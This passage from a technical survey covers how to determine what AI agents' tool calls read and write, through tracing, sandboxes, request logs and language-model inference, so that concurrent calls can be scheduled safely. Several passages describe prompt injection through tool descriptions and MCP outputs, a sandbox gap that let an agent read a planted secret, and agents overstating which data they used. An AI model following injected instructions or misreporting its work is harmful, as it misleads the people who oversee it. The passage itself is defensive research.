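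Copying everything before each call would be slow. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that two existing sandboxes took about 0.8 and 1.1 seconds to save their state, though each agent step changed only a small fraction of it. Saving files took at most 11% of that time, and a footprint that covers only files doesn't require saving memory. The system in *Planarian* (2026) stores the agent's files in ZFS, a *copy-on-write* file system. When a program changes a block of data, ZFS keeps the old block, so a snapshot takes up space only for blocks that change later.

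An *overlay file system* puts a separate layer over the existing files. The call can read the originals, but its changes go into that layer. Afterwards, the layer contains the files the call created or opened for writing, and markers for those it deleted. The operator can inspect the changes and then apply or discard them.

The same idea works for a database if the observer can read all the relevant tables. If a developer ran `create_event` on test copies of the calendar and mail databases, comparing the rows before and after would show a new event and a new sent message, which is the invitation that the tool's author left out of the declaration. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records such differences after MCP-style tool calls as well as shell commands. In one example, a tool moves files and adds a line to a log, while another that might seem equally suitable deletes a shared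 cache.

A before-and-after comparison finds only net writes, so it can't supply the read set. It also misses a file that a call creates and then deletes, or a database value that it changes and then restores, even though another program might have read the value in between. King describes an example in the *git* change that introduced `--no-optional-locks`. The test for the new option couldn't portably check that Git had created no lock file, because the file is gone by the time the command ends, so it checks whether the index has changed instead.

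If another program changes the same files while the call is running, a comparison will include those changes as if the call had made them. Running the call in its own copy of the files avoids this, but the operator then has to merge the results.

### Linking events to the agent's action

A trace can also include events that the tool call didn't cause, because a computer runs many programs at once. For `run_shell`, the software around the model can start a new process for each tool call and trace only that process and its descendants. Separating the events is harder for an MCP server that stays running and handles several tool calls at the same time. The system calls all come from one process, so the process tree doesn't show which tool call caused which event.

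*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) connects system events to the model's responses without changing the agent. Some of its eBPF programs read the agent's messages to and from the model at the functions that encrypt and decrypt them. Others record processes, file accesses and connections. AgentSight then matches events to responses by combining three clues: whether the event came from a descendant of the agent's process, whether it happened within a window of 100–500 milliseconds after a response, and whether its arguments match something in the response, such as a file name. A second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

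These clues are weaker when a response contains several calls, since all of them may start within the same window. They also fail when the effect comes much later. For example, an agent might add an hourly job to `cron`, the service that runs scheduled commands. `cron` then starts the job long after the agent has finished, and the job's process doesn't descend from the agent's.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by labelling each interaction with the model. A process passes the label to its children and to any file it writes, and a process that later opens the file receives the label. In the paper's test, the label passed from the agent to a script, and from the script to the process that `cron` started, so AgentLoupe could trace the job's network connection back to the original request.

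The label identifies an exchange with the model, which may have led to several tool calls, so a footprint for each call would require finer labels. The label also shows only that the exchange influenced an activity, not that the activity's reads and writes belong to a call's footprint. The call that scheduled the job wrote to the schedule, but the job is a separate activity with its own reads and writes. A scheduler must account for both, because the job may run at the same time as a later call.

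*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for processes and files but records only successful operations, so it misses the failed lookups that belong in R. It also links a child process to its parent when the child ends, whether or not the parent used the child's output, which can produce false links.

| System | Added time | Evidence that events were attributed correctly |
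|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | 3.4% for exploring a project, 4.9% for writing code, 0.4% for compiling | Case studies |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% for similar tasks | Two case studies |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2–3.5% for a scripted workload | One scripted scenario, correct in all 30 runs of each configuration |

Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own machine and found overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Results on the first two tasks depend on how many times the agent calls the model, which varies between runs, and each figure averages only three or five runs. Compilation is a better comparison, and there AgentLoupe's labels clearly add more overhead. None of the three evaluations measured accuracy across varied tasks with known answers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or misses a real one.

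### What a trace can miss

A trace records only one path through a program, so a later call may read or write state that the trace doesn't show. For example, if `git status` finds the index out of date, the trace shows a write, but a second run straight afterwards may find nothing to update, and a trace of that run alone would make the command look read-only. Runs with different arguments and files can reveal more. Caruca, a system that derives specifications for command-line programs, uses a language model to help generate such runs.

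Processes outside the call's process tree can also do some of its work while the call is still running. A command that starts a container often sends a request to a service that was already running, and the service creates the files. The trace shows the connection to the service but not those files, unless the observer also traces the service and can tell which requests came from the call.

A program can access a file without making a system call each time. It can *map* the file into memory and then read or change it with ordinary memory instructions. The trace shows the mapping but not which parts of the file the program used. It is safest to count the mapping as a read of the whole file, and also as a write if it lets the program change the file. Linux programs can also use *io_uring*, a queue through which the kernel accepts many operations without a separate system call for each. Cui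 and colleagues list both kinds of access as invisible to Agent-Warden. An observer who needs complete traces can block io_uring, which many programs don't need.

Tracing reveals even less about a network connection. The kernel can report the address and the number of bytes sent, and a probe on the encryption library may recover the message. For `send_email`, the probe could reveal the request to the mail service, but not what the service then changed on its own machines.

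### Upper bounds from a sandbox

A sandbox can provide the upper bound that a trace lacks. If it allows a call to read only resources in a set A and to write only resources in a set B, then in every run

R ⊆ A and W ⊆ B

This holds even for code that nobody has seen run. The trace still helps because it shows which permissions the call normally needs. Someone can use it to choose A and B, which the sandbox then enforces.

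Bobadilla and colleagues run shell commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing tool, which confines the commands to the project folder and cuts off the network. Lasting changes can then occur only where their before-and-after comparison will find them. An operator could restrict `make test` further by letting it read the project and system files but write only to the build folder and a private temporary folder. A test that tried to contact the calendar server on the first of the month would then fail, and the developer would see an error.

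The real call has to run under the same limits as the rehearsal. If an operator rehearses `make test` in a sandbox and then runs it without one, the limits no longer apply, and the rehearsal only shows what the command did in that one run. The operator also has to check for ways around the limits. For example, a folder inside the sandbox may contain a local socket that connects to a service outside it, and that service could write files on the command's behalf.

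*SaltBench* (2026) describes another kind of gap. Its sandbox blocked all network hosts, allowed shell commands to write only in the working folder and a temporary folder, and blocked reads of certain private paths. But the agent's file-reading tool ran in a different process, outside the sandbox, so none of these limits applied to it, and they can't be used to work out what it reads. In the 278 recorded runs checked for this problem, the agent never tried to use the tool on a blocked path. When the researchers planted a secret there as a test, however, the agent could read it and repeat it in its answer until they added separate rules for the tool.

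That sandbox also restricted reads much less than writes, because it blocked reads from a list of paths and allowed all others. The write set then has a narrow upper bound, but the read set may include almost any local file. A command run this way would appear to conflict with every call that writes to the local disk outside the blocked paths. To avoid this, the sandbox has to list the paths a command may read and block the rest.

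Because the sandbox narrowly limits what `make test` can read and write, we no longer have to assume the worst-case footprint for it. Source-code analysis had shown that the calendar and mail tools use only the network, which the sandboxed command can't use. If no remote service can change the local disk, `make test` is therefore independent of `find_events`, `create_event` and `send_email`. This raises the number of pairs known to be independent from three to six out of ten. If `read_file` also runs in a sandbox that exposes only `config.yaml`, the number rises to seven. An eighth pair, `find_events` and `send_email`, remains undecided because both calls go to remote services.

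## Logging requests to shared services

A system-call trace can show that `find_events` contacted the calendar service, but not what it requested. That information is in the request itself. Most online services use HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP request has an address, a *method* such as GET or POST that indicates the kind of request, headers and sometimes a body. The service can log all of these. A *proxy*, a program through which the operator routes the agent's traffic, can also log them if the agent lets it decrypt that traffic.

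Suppose the office assistant's company runs its own calendar server. The server's log might contain these entries:

| Request | Response | Likely footprint |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /events?week=10` | Two events and a version tag | Reads `event:week10/*` |
| `GET /events/17` | Not found | Reads `event:17` as absent |
| `POST /events` | Created `/events/58` | Writes `event:58` |
| `PUT /events/42`, only if the version tag is still `c3` | Refused, because the tag has changed | Reads the version of `event:42`, writes nothing |

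A *version tag* is a label that the service changes whenever the content changes. A client can send the tag back with a write, as in the last row, and the service rejects the write if someone else has changed the content.

The addresses look like file paths, but *GET*, part of the HTTP standard RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), cautions against treating them that way. A service can show the same event at `/events/42` and `/weeks/10`, so aliasing is a problem here too. The service's log can also miss reads, because a cache between the agent and the service may answer a GET request without passing it on.

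### What a method promises

RFC 9110 calls a method *safe* if the client neither requests nor expects any change to the service's state. It also classifies methods as idempotent or not.

| Method | Typical use | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch something | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replace something | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove something | No | Yes |
| PATCH | Change part of something | No | Not guaranteed |
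| POST | Submit data for processing | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

These properties resemble MCP's read-only and idempotent hints, but an HTTP method applies to a single request, whereas a hint applies to every call to a tool. In HTTP, safety and idempotence concern only the effects the client intends. MDN's reference page *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that a server may still write to a log or update its statistics when it answers a safe request. HTTP also doesn't stop a developer from deleting data in response to a GET.

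### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that fetched linked pages before the user clicked on them. Customers of 37signals, a small software company, soon reported that their pages were disappearing. The company's applications used ordinary links for deletion, and following a link sends a GET request. According to *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's Signal v. Noise blog, the program also bypassed the "Are you sure?" prompts, which appeared only when a person clicked.

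Marissa Mayer of Google told Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, that the accelerator skipped addresses containing a question mark, on the assumption that links for actions such as deletion would have one. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletions should use buttons instead of links, but said that many sites did not follow the standard.

Under the standard at the time, a GET request "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the official definition of "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions for valid reasons. In the comments on the company's post, David Heinemeier Hansson argued that many developers had considered a login page a valid reason, because it kept automated programs out. Web Accelerator got past the login because it ran on the user's own computer. An agent that acts with a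 user's login can reach the same links.

A GET can also have less visible effects. One commenter described a system that locked a record whenever someone requested it for editing, so that nobody else could open it. A GET in a log is therefore good evidence of a read, but it doesn't prove that the write set is empty. The owner of a service can make GET requests more reliably read-only by handling them through a database account without write permission.

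### Reads sent by POST

Many services also use POST for reads. Clients of GraphQL, a query language for online services, usually send every request by POST to a single address, and the body determines whether the request reads or changes data. *Remote procedure calls*, in which a client names a function for the server to run, often work the same way. For example, a client that reaches an MCP server over HTTP sends each tool call by POST. A log of HTTP methods and addresses would show identical entries for `find_events` and `create_event`.

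A proxy that can parse the request body can distinguish a GraphQL query from a *mutation*, GraphQL's name for an operation that changes data, although this also relies on the service's developers having used the right label. For a remote procedure call, the proxy can extract only a function name and arguments, which the client already had before making the call.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains HTTP, has twice tried to provide a way to mark requests that carry a body but only read data. *The Safe Response Header Field* (1998) let a server mark a POST as safe to repeat, but the mark arrived with the response, too late to help schedule that request. The IETF retired it in 2021. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, June 2026) defined a method that carries a body like POST but is safe and idempotent like GET. A search now sent as `POST /feed` can become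 `QUERY /feed`, and a proxy can recognise it as a read without parsing the body. What the request reads still depends on the search terms in the body. Adoption has only begun. *The HTTP QUERY Method Implemented in Python* notes that client libraries, web frameworks and content delivery networks still need to add support.

### From a request log to a read set

Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, uses a request log to detect when an agent has worked from outdated information. S-Bus is a server that stores text for several agents. Each entry has a key, a version number and content. The server handles reads and writes as follows:

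1. An agent sends a GET for a key, along with its own identifier. The server adds the key and its current version to that agent's log before returning the content.
2. When the agent wants to write, it sends a *commit* containing a key k, the version v it expects that key to have, and the new content.
3. The server takes the agent's log as its read set and locks the store so that nothing can change during the check.
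4. It compares each logged version with the current one. If any key other than k has changed, it rejects the commit.
5. It also rejects the commit if k no longer has version v. Otherwise, it stores the new content and raises the version number by one.

If L is the agent's log and cur(x) is the current version of key x, the server accepts the commit only when

cur(k) = v, and cur(k′) = v′ for every (k′, v′) in L with k′ ≠ k

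An agent whose write is rejected rereads the changed entries and redoes its work. HTTP's version tags protect only the resource the client is writing. S-Bus also protects the other entries the agent has read, without requiring the agent to declare them.

In Khan's example, four agents fix a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them, responsible for a migration script and for test data, read version 3 of a shared database schema, written for PostgreSQL. Another agent then commits version 4, which switches the database to SQLite. When the first two agents try to commit their work, the server finds version 3 of the schema in each agent's log and rejects both commits, so the agents redo their work for SQLite. Without this check, both agents would save work written for PostgreSQL, and nobody would get an error.

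Khan also had groups of four agents design data-processing systems. When the server recorded outdated reads but didn't reject them, 590 of 639 commits came from agents whose logs contained an outdated version. With rejection on, none of 638 did. This shows the server applies its rule, but the count relies on the same log, so it excludes any reads the log missed. The count also doesn't show that the outdated reads did any harm. In a separate test of 600 runs in which each agent wrote to its own entry, a language model judged every result coherent, with or without the check.

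The log also doesn't protect against phantoms, which are new entries that would have matched an earlier search. It records only the keys that the agent fetched, so adding such an entry doesn't cause a rejection.

### How much the log covers

An agent's earlier results stay in its context, so it can fetch an entry in step 5 and use it again in step 12 without sending another request.

Khan measured the effect on coding tasks with agents running GPT-4o-mini. The server could observe only 26.1% of the 128,622 counted reads as requests in the same step. The rest were counted because the model's output named an entry without a matching request. The observable share ranged from 16.4% to 48.9% across ten kinds of task. Matching names is a rough method, because an agent may mention an entry without relying on it or rely on one without naming it.

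Coverage looks much better over a whole session. When agents listed the entries they had used, the session log contained 99.8% of them. The agents had fetched 44.3% in the same step and 55.5% earlier. These figures are consistent with the first measurement only if "unobserved" there means "not fetched in this step", which is how Khan explains the difference. But elsewhere the paper defines an unobserved read as one with no earlier request in the whole session.

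The agents' lists were also unreliable. Khan had 400 step-entry pairs checked. Language-model judges found that the agents overstated their use of entries by 32%, and a human annotator found that they overstated it by 49%. Khan therefore estimates that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads.

That bound can be low because agents overstate their use, even if the log missed few of the real reads they reported. Suppose agents claim 1,000 uses, of which 998 are in the log and 680 are genuine. At most 680 claims can be both genuine and logged, which gives a bound below 70%. But only two claims are missing from the log, so it must contain at least 678 of the 680 genuine ones. The log could also have missed reads that the agents didn't report, which this calculation doesn't count, so the share of all genuine reads that the log covers is unknown. The check of the agents' lists came from a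 simpler test with one agent, so the error rates may differ when several agents work together. Khan also tried using language models to find reads in the agents' text.

### What a call reads and what a decision depends on

No call read the entry in step 12, so the missing requests don't belong in any call's footprint. They matter because the agent's decision depended on that entry. Suppose the assistant searches week 10, sees that Tuesday is free, and calls `create_event`. According to its footprint, the call reads nothing in the calendar, but the choice of Tuesday depends on everything the search covered. If another agent books Tuesday between the search and the call, `create_event` still works as declared and the assistant double-books the day.

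Let D be the shared state on which the agent's decision to make call t depended. If a single agent gets all its information about that state through its own calls, then

D ⊆ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₜ₋₁

where each R is the read set of an earlier call. When a scheduler runs calls that the model has already issued, it needs only their own read and write sets, because none of the decisions can change. To find out whether a call is still appropriate after someone else has changed the shared state, it needs D as well.

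The union on the right is often too large. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the software around a model shortens tool results before the model reads them, and later drops old turns. The service's log may therefore list information that never reached the model. The union can also be too small for a group of agents. Khan's work on concurrency anomalies, discussed earlier, describes an agent that read a ticket and passed its conclusion to another agent while the ticket's author was still changing it. The first agent wrote nothing to the store, so no commit triggered a check, and the second agent acted on outdated information that it had never requested itself.

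Even a change to something the agent relied on may be harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent putting a validated data snapshot into use. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes the action unsafe. In the paper's tests on a PostgreSQL database, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that remained safe after such changes. The researchers scripted the changes, so this percentage depends on their choice of cases. Checking each action's specific conditions blocked none of the safe actions, but missed all five hazards that the conditions didn't mention.

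The paper also found that the software should record the version instead of asking the model to repeat it. When the check used the version the model gave, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the model sometimes gave a wrong number that matched the new version. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the check used the version recorded at the time of the read.

### Services one owns and services one doesn't

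A request log is most useful when the operator owns the service and every request goes through it. S-Bus also requires agents to identify themselves honestly and requests to arrive in order. HTTP/2 doesn't guarantee that order. If the schema is on one S-Bus server and the migration script is on another, the second server's log doesn't contain the read of the schema, so the agent has to declare that read itself.

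If the assistant's company owned both the calendar and mail servers, it could find the missing invitation in their logs. The calendar server logs `POST /events`, and the mail server logs the message that the calendar server sends. If both entries have the same request identifier, the company can add `mail:sent` to the footprint of `create_event`.

The company could also settle whether `find_events` and `send_email` are independent, the last undecided pair among the first five calls. A log gives only a lower bound on what a call reads and writes, but these two calls are independent if calendar searches run without write permission and neither server can read or change the other's data while handling these requests. That would bring the pairs known to be independent to eight of ten, the most the true footprints allow.

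For `enrich_contact`, the company has only its own proxy's log, which might show a POST to `/v1/enrich` with Ana's name and email address, and a response with her job title. The company can then tell exactly what it sent and received, but the URL doesn't show which records the provider consulted or whether it kept Ana's details.

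## Effects inferred by language models

When outsiders can't inspect a tool's code or safely run it, its name, description and documentation may be their only evidence of its effects. A person reading these would draw on general knowledge of software, such as the fact that calendar services often email invitees. A language model can do the same for thousands of tools at little cost. Developers have given models four tasks of this kind, each with different evidence.

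| Task | What the model receives | How someone can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a call's footprint | The tool's name, description and arguments | Read the source code or run the tool, if access becomes possible |
| Extract effects from documentation or code | A manual page or the source code | Run the program under tracing |
| Reconstruct what an agent read | The text the agent wrote | Compare it with a request log and human judgements |
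| Write a new tool and its declaration | An agent's request and read access to the system | Trace the tool or enforce the declared limits |

### Typical effects and possible effects

Many different programs can fit the same description. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, call a vulnerability *necessary* if every program that fits the description has it, and *plausible* if at least one does. The same distinction works for effects. Let I(M) be the set of programs that fit a description M, and let E(p) be the effects of program p. If the description is true, the actual program p* is in the set, so

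⋂ E(p) ⊆ E(p*) ⊆ ⋃ E(p), taken over every p in I(M)

The effects common to all these programs are a lower bound on the tool's effects, and the effects of all of them combined are an upper bound. Every program that fits the description of `create_event` adds an event to a calendar. Some also send invitations, and one might send usage figures to another company, as `write_file` did in the Brown University example. The upper bound from a description alone is therefore close to the worst-case footprint.

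A model asked what `create_event` does will usually describe a typical program, so its answer is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the actual tool's effects. The answer may include an invitation that the tool doesn't send and leave out a log that it does write. Better evidence, such as documentation or source code, narrows the range of possible programs, but the answer can still contain both kinds of error. Documentation omits details, and a model reading source code can miss a function call that a complete call graph would contain.

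As with hand-written declarations, a missing effect can lead to a wrong final state, while an invented one only makes a call wait. Suppose the wait costs d seconds, repairing a wrong order costs c seconds, and the effect is real with probability p. Leaving it out costs pc on average and including it costs d, so the scheduler should include it whenever

p > d/c

If waiting takes two seconds and repairing a mistake takes ten minutes, the threshold is 1/300, or about 0.3%. A model asked for a tool's likely effects would leave out most effects that improbable. When the mistake is sending an email that can't be unsent, c is larger, so the threshold is even lower.

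### Predictions from a tool's metadata

Predicting effects from metadata matters because outsiders often have nothing else. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry offered a remote address but neither a package nor a link to source code.

The program MCPSec looks for tools that could pass an attacker's text to an agent's model. It gives GPT-5.4 each tool's name, description and argument format. GPT-5.4 lists the services and stores that the tool might use, including ones with only weak support in the metadata, and predicts how data moves between them. Ordinary code then assembles these predictions into possible paths from an outside source to the agent. Finally, GPT-5.4 judges whether each path could carry an attack and describes how the attack would work.

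Zhang and colleagues tested MCPSec on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers, giving it the tools' metadata but not their source code. It flagged 143 of the tools. Human evaluators judged the predictions first from the same metadata, and then again after reading the code.

| Evidence available to the evaluators | Predicted outside source accepted | Attack scenario accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 96.5% | 85.3% |
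| Metadata and source code | 93.7% | 73.4%, plus 2.1% partly |

At least 14 scenarios therefore seemed plausible to people who saw only the metadata but failed when those people read the code. Among the 38 scenarios that the code fully or partly contradicted, the most common problem was that the tool returned only identifiers, counts or status codes instead of the outside text. The model had named the wrong source in nine of the 38.

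The combined figure of 75.5% measures whether attack scenarios fit the code, not whether a footprint is accurate. The figure for outside sources comes closer to measuring the accuracy of a read set, but it doesn't show whether the model found every source that a tool reads. Neither figure covers what the tools write. The labelling exercise in *CAREFUL-Bench*, described earlier, included functions that write, but people and models judged only which of them were destructive.

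The experiment also tested a way to make a model miss less. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable, and MCPSec had flagged 94 of them. An agent that used the same model and could revise its answers, but didn't follow MCPSec's separate steps, found 81. It tended to judge each tool as a whole, and treated operations such as merging a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) as trusted. MCPSec examined each returned field and identified the pull request's title as something other users can edit. The same approach would help with footprints, because it reveals that a tool whose purpose is to write also reads something.

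High recall is easier to achieve when a program flags most tools. MCPSec flagged 81% of the 177 tools with GPT-5.4. With Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it flagged 154 and 164, including all 95 vulnerable tools both times. Zhang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the other 82 tools were safe, partly because testing some of them would have been unethical or impractical, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

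### Documentation for the syntax, execution for the effects

Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, give the model a much narrower task. Their system works out what command-line programs do, and uses the model only to learn how to run them:

1. GPT-4o reads a command's manual page or help text and writes a formal description of its syntax. The description lists the available flags and options, and gives each argument a type, such as a path or a whole number.
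2. Caruca checks that the description is well formed. If it isn't, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.
3. A generator produces valid commands from the description, with up to four flags or options each. It pairs every command with different starting conditions. For example, a path may lead to a file, an empty folder, a folder with something in it, or nothing.
4. Caruca runs each combination in a sandbox, traces its system calls and compares the files before and after.
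5. Fixed rules turn the results into a specification.

This produces more than 8.7 million combinations for `rm`, which deletes files. The resulting specification distinguishes `rm path`, which deletes a file but fails on a folder, from `rm -r path`, which deletes either.

This division of work limits the harm from a model's mistakes. If GPT-4o invents a flag, running the command will usually produce an error instead of a false effect. But if it leaves out a real flag, Caruca never tests that flag and may miss what it does. GPT-4o described 116 of 120 commands perfectly. Its description of `sort` lacked three options, one of which names a program that `sort` runs to compress temporary files. That program could have effects of its own, so omitting the option could leave the footprint incomplete.

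Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications for 60 commands with handwritten specifications for four existing systems. Caruca's were correct for every command except `git`, which needs a populated `.git` folder that Caruca's model of starting conditions doesn't include. The comparison also exposed errors in the handwritten specifications. For example, one specification wrongly treated `ps`, which lists running programs, as depending only on its input.

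This is strong evidence that generated runs can replace handwritten specifications for ordinary commands, but the specifications only had to contain what those four systems use. For the largest set, 52 commands, Lamprou and colleagues compared only the uses in the original system's tests. The result therefore doesn't show that Caruca found everything the 60 commands could read or write.

Lamprou and colleagues also compared Caruca's runs with about 666,000 commands from scripts on GitHub. Caruca had run 10% of them exactly. The share rose to 97.78% when they treated different paths, numbers, strings and argument counts as equivalent. Treating strings as equivalent is reasonable for `echo`, which prints its arguments, but not for `xargs`, which runs another command named in its arguments. They acknowledge this, and when they treated strings as equivalent only for commands that print or filter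 text, about 35% matched. Argument counts could matter too. In their example, if `rm` wrote an extra file whenever someone deleted five files at once, Caruca would miss it after testing only smaller numbers of files.

Caruca also doesn't vary *environment variables*, named settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Its specifications are therefore well-tested lower bounds on a command's effects. They help predict what a new call will do when it resembles the runs Caruca has tried, but the command may have other effects that none of those runs triggered.

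### Reads reconstructed from an agent's text

The third task is to identify what an agent's decision depended on, which can include information it fetched many steps earlier. Khan tested whether a second model could recover these dependencies from the agent's text. Agents running GPT-4o-mini worked on 21 coding tasks, five times each, with 20 steps per run. At every step, the agent listed which of four shared entries it had used. The second model received the agent's proposed change and the entries' names and current content, but not the agent's list.

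In the table, *recall* is the share of entries on the agents' lists that a method found, and *precision* is the share of the method's entries that were on the lists.

| Method | Steps tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for entry names | 2,100 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 630 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 630 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The name search did badly because agents often describe an entry without naming it. It found none of the listed entries in two of the ten kinds of task. The models did much better, but GPT-4o missed about four in ten of the listed entries, and about one in twelve of the entries it returned wasn't on the list.

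It is hard to tell how many of these differences were mistakes, because the agents' own lists included entries they hadn't used. Model judges found that 32% of the listed uses were false, and a human annotator found that 49% were. If the lists also included every real use, a perfect method, which found exactly the entries an agent used, would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.51 to 0.68, because it would leave out the false claims. GPT-4o's recall of 0.59 could therefore come from a good method or a poor one. GPT-4o-mini's recall of 0.77 is higher than the perfect method's, which suggests that it repeated some of the agents' false claims.

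The main judge model and the annotator both gave a clear yes or no in only 93 of the 400 cases, and they agreed on 90 of those. Agreement between the two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only moderate. Even a person who reads carefully often can't easily tell whether a piece of text depended on a particular entry.

Finding a missing read also isn't enough to protect the agent's work. Khan tried a program that searched the agent's text for references to shared entries, fetched each entry again and logged the new version. The check before each write then passed because the logged version was current. But the agent had written its text from the old version, and nothing made it rewrite the text. The final state was as corrupt as without the program. The software has to either record the version the agent used, so that the check can detect the problem, or have the agent redo the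 work with the new version.

False additions to the log can also slow agents down. In another test, a proxy added entries whose names it found in messages to and from the model. This raised coverage of the agents' lists by less than 0.2 percentage points. The share of writes that succeeded fell by 2.1 percentage points with four entries in the store and by 47.2 with twelve, probably because many of the added reads were only passing mentions. The agents' work stayed safe, but the slowdown was too large to ignore.

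### Tools that a model writes

CoAgent replaces the shell with narrower tools that a second model, called the ToolSmith, writes on request. The ToolSmith first explores the target system with read-only commands and registers the resources it finds, along with an initial set of tools.

When a working agent needs a new tool, it sends the ToolSmith a description or the shell command it wants to run. The ToolSmith decides what the command reads and writes, adds any missing resources to the list, and writes scripts to make and undo the change. It then returns a tool with slots for the arguments. The ToolSmith may read anything in the target system but may not change it, so its exploration can't make another agent's information out of date.

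Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks of diagnosing and repairing programs on a Kubernetes cluster. The tool library started empty. Both CoAgent and an ordinary agent with a shell used the model DeepSeek v4 pro.

| | Agent with a shell | CoAgent with the ToolSmith |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 45 of 71 | 63 of 71 |
| Total time | 6,118 seconds | 4,910 seconds |
| Model cost | 0.75 dollars | 0.64 dollars |

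The final library had 25 tools, 13 for reading and 12 for writing. Half of them already existed after the first 13 tasks. This shows that a fairly small set of narrow tools can replace the shell for a group of related tasks.

The higher pass rate doesn't show that the tools' declarations were accurate. Lyu and colleagues attribute it mainly to guidance from the tool list. For example, a tool called `list_service_ports` suggests comparing port numbers. The ToolSmith also kept its context throughout the 71 tasks, whereas the shell agent started each task without context from earlier ones. The comparison measured task completion, and an agent can complete a task using a tool whose declaration omits a write, as long as no other agent needs the same resource at that moment. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often the ToolSmith's footprints were wrong.

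The ToolSmith also has to classify each write as a blind write or a read-modify-write, and a mistake can lose data. CoAgent skips a lower-ranked agent's late write if a higher-ranked agent's blind write is already in place. If two agents each add a line to a file and the ToolSmith wrongly classifies this as a blind write, CoAgent leaves out the lower-ranked agent's late line, although the file should contain both. Comparing footprints wouldn't expose the error, because both agents' footprints correctly include the file.

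As mentioned earlier, agents using DeepSeek v4 flash misjudged whether a change affected their plans 5% of the time. CoAgent notified them of a change only if the declared footprints overlapped, so wrong footprints would add to these failures. If the declarations missed one in ten harmful conflicts and the model misjudged 5% of the rest, the total failure rate would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%.

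### Asking for an upper bound

The question "What does this tool read and write?" invites a description of the typical case. To get a more cautious answer, the developer can ask the model to justify leaving things out:

1. Give the model a fixed list of resource types, such as local files, calendar events, sent mail, contact records and other remote services.
2. For each type, ask whether the evidence rules out a read, and then whether it rules out a write. Include every effect that the evidence doesn't rule out.
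3. Ask separately about indirect effects, including notifications, caches, programs that the tool starts, jobs it schedules and anything that happens when it fails.
4. Use a pattern such as `event:*` if the exact resource is unknown.
5. Repeat the questions with other models and take the union of their answers.

The software that processes the answer should treat a missing or unclear reply as "may read and write". It should also require the model to quote the evidence for each exclusion, so that a person or program can check the quotation.

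The last step helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent, because the models read the same description and probably learned from many of the same documents. If the description omits an unusual effect, all of them may miss it. With independent errors, three models that each had a 10% chance of missing an effect would all miss it only 0.1% of the time.

The second step often returns the worst-case footprint when applied strictly, because a short description rules out very little. A developer can accept exclusions that seem safe enough, but the result is then a cautious estimate instead of an upper bound. A sandbox can still make the estimate an upper bound by blocking access to everything outside it.

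The tool's author usually wrote the description, the argument names and the code comments, and the model has no independent way to confirm them. If a description calls a tool read-only, the model may repeat the claim, and a developer may mistake the repetition for a second piece of evidence. A dishonest author could also include an instruction to classify the tool as harmless. The model might follow it, because models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text and sometimes follow instructions that were supposed to be data. MCPSec's results don't cover this danger, because Zhang and colleagues assume that descriptions are truthful and exclude malicious servers.

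One precaution is to let the tool author's description add effects but never remove them. If the description of `create_event` mentions invitations, the model adds `mail:sent`. If it states that the tool has no side effects, the model ignores this and looks for other evidence. This keeps false descriptions from removing real effects, but it also makes honest descriptions less useful.

### `make test` and `create_event`

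For `run_shell("make test")`, a model given only the command can predict that the command reads source files and writes to a build folder, because most projects work that way. Nothing in the command indicates that it also reads `config.yaml`. A model that also receives the project's build file and tests can find the line that opens `config.yaml`. It might also find a test that contacts the calendar server only on the first of the month, which wouldn't appear in ten traces from other days. The developer could confirm this by setting the sandbox's clock to that date and running the test.

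Caruca's general approach works poorly for `make test`. The manual page for `make` explains its options, but the effects come from the project's own files, much as the effects of `xargs` come from the command it runs. Caruca can also examine one specific command under chosen conditions. If those conditions included the whole project, the result would be about the same as tracing `make test` in a sandbox, and the model would add little.

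The name and arguments of `create_event(Tuesday of week 10)` clearly indicate a write to the calendar, but it is uncertain whether the call also sends an invitation. A model asked for the most likely footprint might return only `event:week10/*`, especially if the arguments don't list any guests. If it is instead asked whether the evidence rules out a write to the mailbox, it should answer no, because many calendar services send invitations. The footprint then includes `mail:sent`, and the scheduler creates the event before it sends the email to Ana. If this service doesn't send invitations, the email is delayed unnecessarily by a second or two.

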